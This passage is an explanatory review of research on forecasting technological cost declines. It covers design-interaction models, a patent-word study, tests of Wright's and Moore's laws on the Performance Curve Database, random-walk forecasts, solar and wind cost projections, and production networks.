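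The predicted fall in cost depends on the assumption about how attempts grow. If attempts grow only as the square root of cumulative production, perhaps because larger factories mostly repeat what they already do, the exponent measured against production is half of 1/(γd*). If attempts grow exponentially over time at a rate g, the cost falls exponentially at the rate g/(γd*), which is the generalised form of Moore's law.

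Basnet and Magee tested a prediction of this second kind in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (2017). They had data on 27 technologies, whose performance improved by 3% to 65% a year. But they apparently could find a design structure matrix for only one technology with a known improvement rate. Making a matrix for something like a jet engine means interviewing many engineers, and for products designed thirty years ago it may be impossible.

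They had a physical reason to expect large differences in connectivity. The engineer Daniel Whitney had compared computer chips with high-power machines. Parts that pass power to one another have to match electrically or mechanically to avoid wasting it, so changing one means changing its neighbours. High power also causes side effects such as heat, and designers make one part do several jobs to limit weight. Chips process information at very low power, so their designers can deliberately mismatch the parts so that changing one doesn't disturb the next.

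Since matrices were unavailable, Basnet and Magee counted words in patents. Two researchers read 60 patents from five technologies and noted words that tended to appear where an inventor described parts or functions interfering with one another. After discarding words that were rare, specific to a few fields or often misleading, they kept six: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". In the patents they read, these words signalled an interaction 72% to 98% of the time. They then calculated what share of all words these six made up in roughly the 100 most-cited relevant patents for each technology.

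Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.002) but accounts for only about 31% of the variation in improvement rates. The correlation stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in twenty random selections of 14 technologies, so one or two unusual cases do not explain it.

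The words may not measure interconnection at all. Aircraft have the highest count, as one might expect, but CT scanners have the lowest and MRI scanners are also near the bottom, even though Basnet and Magee list the MRI machine among the complex products that would be laborious to map. Inventors in slow-moving fields may also write more about failures and disadvantages, which would produce the same correlation even if design had no effect on progress.

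Even if the words are a good measure, the study tests a different equation from the one in the 2011 paper. Basnet and Magee took theirs from their own extension of the model, *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016). In that equation, a technology's annual rate of improvement depends on the growth of usable ideas across all of science and technology, on how its performance scales with design variables such as size, and on the inverse of its connectivity. They left scaling out of the test and suggest that this is one reason the correlation is only moderate.

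Their connectivity is also an average over components. The three-component design above has an average connectivity of 2 but a design complexity of 3, and in the 2011 model the long-run rate of improvement depends on the design complexity. The correlation therefore modestly supports the general idea that interactions slow progress, but it does not test the role of bottlenecks.

Frenken proposed another kind of test in 2011, in which people would solve problems of differing complexity. The experimenter would choose the design structure matrix and could count every attempt, so neither the matrix nor the number of attempts would need a proxy. The experiment could also show how far people depart from blind search, and whether their costs still follow a power law when they do.

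## How did this work lead to Oxford's research on experience curves?

In 2007 Farmer and Trancik had not measured the error rate of their forecasts. To do so, they needed past costs for many technologies. Béla Nagy and others at the Santa Fe Institute therefore built the Performance Curve Database, an online collection of cost and production records from research articles, government reports and market research.

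Nagy, Farmer, Trancik and Quan Bui of St. John's College in Santa Fe used the database to test six proposed laws on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar cells, aluminium, beer and many industrial chemicals. They posted a preprint of their paper, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, in July 2012. The journal version appeared in February 2013, after Farmer had left for Oxford.

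### Testing six laws

Each record had to cover at least ten consecutive years of cost and production, measured in the same units. The longest ran for 39 years. The researchers tested each law by hindcasting from every possible starting year.

| Law | What predicts the cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright with a lag | Cumulative production one year earlier | Similar to Wright |
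| Moore | Time | Slightly worse than Wright at long range |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse at long range |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Poor forecasts, dropped from the ranking |

Nordhaus's law fitted past data well but forecast badly, because an extra variable mostly fits noise when the records are short. Goddard's law, which attributes falling costs entirely to economies of scale, forecast only slightly worse than Wright's law, so scale probably explains much of what looks like learning.

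Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

For all the laws that remained in the ranking, the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 a year. Nagy and colleagues express this as 2.5% a year, but that figure describes the square root, not the error itself, which grows by a larger amount each year. For solar electricity, they expected a forecast to be wrong by a factor of about 2 after 11 years and about 5 after 21 years.

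### Why Wright's and Moore's laws nearly tied

Sahal's 1979 argument explains the near-tie. If cumulative production grows exponentially from n₀ at a rate a, then t = (1/a) log(n/n₀). Putting this into Moore's law gives

c = c₀ (n/n₀)^(−b/a)

which is Wright's law with α = b/a. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology in the database, and that the exponents they measured were close to b/a. In a seminar at Oxford, Nagy called the relationship "Sahal's Law".

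Cumulative production of solar modules, for example, grew at a rate of 0.318 a year and their prices fell at 0.121 in the data that Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used for *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.38, the same exponent they found by fitting Wright's law directly. This exponent corresponds to a progress ratio of 77%, the same as in the 2007 review.

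The algebra works whether or not production causes the fall in cost. Engineers may learn by making more panels, or falling prices may lead people to buy more of them. Both trends could also have some other cause, such as progress in materials science.

An exponent can be very misleading, as in the case of milk. In the same data, milk production improved by about 2% a year while cumulative output grew by only 0.7%, which gives an exponent of 2.6. If production were the cause, doubling cumulative output would make dairy farming six times as efficient. Part of this absurd figure comes from how Lafond and colleagues estimated production before the records began, but Sahal's formula also gives an exponent above 1 for any product that improves faster than its output grows.

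Researchers can distinguish the two laws only when production growth speeds up or slows down. Solar production was doubling about every three years. If it had begun to double every eighteen months, Wright's law with a 77% progress ratio would imply that costs fell by about 16% a year instead of about 8%, while Moore's law would imply no change. The database had too few such cases to show which law was more accurate.

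In 2011, Nagy, Farmer, Trancik and J. P. Gonzales had found that information technologies improved faster than exponentially over long periods. This was one hint in favour of Wright's law, because it led Nagy and colleagues to suspect that Moore's law would do worse over longer spans than their data covered.

### The solar forecast for 2020

Nagy and colleagues also used Moore's law and data from 1977 to 2009 to predict that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. The range shows the expected size of the error, so an outcome outside it would not have been very surprising. The forecast is probably in 2005 dollars, since the data appear to be the same series as Our World in Data's *Cost of generating electricity (new capacity) using photovoltaic cells in the US* (2019).

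The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory estimated that a typical American home system cost about $2.70 per watt in early 2020. The electricity costs about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 10 cents in 2005 dollars, assuming 15% average output and a 30-year loan at 5%, as before. Maintenance adds a cent or two. The total was near the top of the range and close to double the central forecast.

The method did better for large solar plants. Nagy and colleagues noted that electricity from these plants typically cost two-thirds as much as electricity from home systems, which implies a forecast of about 4 cents for 2020. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the world average for new plants that year at 5.7 cents, or about 4.4 cents in 2005 dollars. Panels had become cheap, but American households still paid a lot for sales, permits and installation.

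### From a trend line to a probability

The solar forecast also exposed a weakness in the method. Prices had risen above the trend before 2009, partly because materials had become more expensive. Since the forecast followed the fitted line, it implied that prices would drop back to it within a year.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from the latest price instead. François Lafond is an economist at INET Oxford. They treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift:

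y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + ε_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change and ε_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. This is the random walk that McNerney and colleagues had considered for coal prices, with a downward trend added. In this model, a price that has risen above its old trend has no tendency to return to it.

To forecast τ years ahead, they took the average yearly change over the past m years and continued it from the latest price. Such a forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, and because the estimated trend is itself uncertain. The shocks contribute K²τ to the variance of the error. The estimated trend has a variance of K²/m, and continuing it for τ years multiplies this by τ². Together they give

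variance of the error = K² (τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast 20 years ahead based on five yearly changes, the terms in brackets are 20 and 80, so most of the uncertainty comes from the estimated trend. With 33 yearly changes, they are 20 and about 12. A longer record therefore greatly reduces the uncertainty from the estimated trend, but not the uncertainty from future shocks.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, mostly from the Performance Curve Database. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of prices. The errors grew with time as the formula predicted, but the average squared error was about twice as large as expected.

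They corrected this by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next year. The predicted errors then matched the real ones well, but the researchers had chosen the size of the carry-over to produce that match. Estimating it directly from the price records gave a much smaller value, 0.25 instead of 0.63. The match is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although a single value did fit the errors at nearly all time horizons.

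The choice of technologies is a bigger problem. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 that had not improved by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear power, crude oil and gas pipelines. They chose which to drop using each technology's whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The test therefore shows how accurate the method is for technologies that improve over the long run, but not how often a promising young technology will fail to improve, as nuclear power did.

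For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond started from a price of $0.82 per watt in 2013. They expected prices to keep falling by about 10% a year, with roughly a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030. Their formula gives a median of about 25 cents for 2025 and a 95% range from 5 cents to $1.23. The actual price of 9 cents, or about 7 cents in 2013 dollars, is inside the range but near the bottom, partly because of a glut of modules.

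Lafond and colleagues then developed the same kind of forecast for Wright's law and tested it on 51 technologies. Even when they gave the method the true future production, which a forecaster wouldn't know, it did only slightly better than Moore's law. Cumulative production adds up many years of output, which smooths out booms and slumps, so it often grows at a nearly steady rate and the two laws give similar forecasts.

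### Does buying more make a technology cheaper?

In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer used American military production in the Second World War to separate the effect of production on costs from the effect of time. Governments ordered weapons because they needed them, not because they had become cheap, and output surged and then collapsed. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to growing experience and to a trend over time that did not depend on production.

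This is the best evidence in the programme that production lowers costs, but it also suggests that an ordinary experience curve overstates the effect. If the same split applied to solar modules, production would account for 0.19 of the exponent of 0.38. Doubling cumulative production would then cut the price by 12%, not 23%, and the rest of the fall would happen regardless of production. It is uncertain whether wartime factories are a good guide to solar panels.

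In *Wright Meets Markowitz* (2019), Rupert Way, Lafond, Farmer and colleagues returned to the portfolio problem from 2007. They studied an investor dividing money between two technologies that follow Wright's law with random shocks. They found that concentrating on either technology can be better than shifting a little money to the other. The best division depends on how fast and how reliably the technologies improve, how much experience each already has, and how much the investor cares about risk and the distant future.

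Way, Matthew Ives, Penny Mealy and Farmer applied Wright's law to the whole energy system in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022). They forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and the electrolysers that make hydrogen from water. They estimated that replacing fossil fuels by about 2050 would save around $12 trillion compared with continuing to rely on them, not counting the benefits of less climate change.

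This estimate assumes that deployment itself makes these technologies cheaper. If much of the fall in cost comes with time instead, a slower transition would look better by comparison. The researchers also did not simulate the electricity grid hour by hour, so they could not check directly that supply would always meet demand. But they included the costs of batteries, hydrogen-based fuels for long-term storage and a larger grid, which partly answers the objection that cheap solar power is unavailable at night.

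### From components to production networks

McNerney and Farmer also extended their interest in connected parts from single designs to whole economies. In *How Production Networks Amplify Economic Growth* (2022), they and their colleagues studied industries that buy from one another. When a steelmaker becomes more efficient, cars become cheaper even if carmakers change nothing. If wages stay constant, the rate at which an industry's price falls is

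r_i = g_i + Σ_j a_ij r_j

Here g_i is the industry's own rate of improvement, a_ij is the share of its costs spent on goods from industry j, and r_j is the rate at which the price of those goods falls. Suppose every industry improves by 1% a year and spends half its costs on other industries' goods. Prices then fall by 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …, or 2% a year. Prices did tend to fall faster in industries with longer supply chains, and countries with longer chains tended to grow faster.

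Connections therefore have the opposite effect from the one in the 2011 design model, because a buyer can pay less for the same steel without redesigning anything.

Anton Pichler, Lafond and Farmer found a similar dependence between inventions in *Technological Interdependencies Predict Innovation Dynamics* (2020). They used American patents from 1836 to 2017 to predict how fast patenting would grow in each field, and their predictions were about 20% better on average when they included growth in the fields it relied on. This supports the broad idea that technologies depend on one another, but it does not test the formula for design complexity.

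### Which law does the group use now?

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of work at INET Oxford, including research on cost forecasting, diffusion curves and patent networks. Diffusion curves track how widely people use a technology. They matter for Wright's law because forecasters have to predict production before they can predict the cost in a given year.

Benjamin Wagenvoort worked on this problem in his Oxford doctorate under Lafond, Farmer and Ives. For his thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), he assembled 120 historical records of technologies that spread slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levelled off. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026), Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues used these patterns to forecast that solar power will supply about 85 trillion kilowatt-hours a year by 2050, roughly as much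 useful energy as the world consumes today. Their 90% range runs from 18 to 290 trillion. Even if Wright's law were exactly right, this uncertainty about production would make the cost forecast uncertain too.

In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (November 2026), Baumgärtner and Farmer divided the cost of solar and wind power into parts, much as McNerney and colleagues had done for coal. They collected about 20,000 data points, covering 65 countries for solar and 68 for wind. Since 1990, the costs of solar modules and of everything else needed to build a solar plant have each fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen.

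The difference changes the forecast for wind. A single experience curve for wind power, like the one in the 2022 energy study, implies its cost will keep falling. Baumgärtner and Farmer instead expect it to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, because installation and other costs will remain even if turbines become very cheap. They suggest that larger turbines are cheaper per unit of power but harder to install.

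One of their conclusions is misleading. They compare a fivefold reduction in solar costs due to China with a 10,000-fold reduction since 1957, and calculate that China accounts for only 0.05% of the total decline. Most of the decline in dollars came when solar power was extremely expensive, so any recent improvement looks tiny. On the logarithmic scale they use for forecasting, a fivefold reduction is about 17% of a 10,000-fold one.

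Their main forecasts use Moore's law "for simplicity", while their table of methods and appendix use Wright's. They call the choice of the best method an open question. Lafond and colleagues had already suggested choosing by purpose, because Moore's law is simpler if production keeps growing as before, while Wright's is more useful for predicting what a policy would achieve, provided that production causes costs to fall.

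Solar cost forecasts based on the two laws should soon diverge. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that solar electricity in 2050 will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible deployment scenarios.
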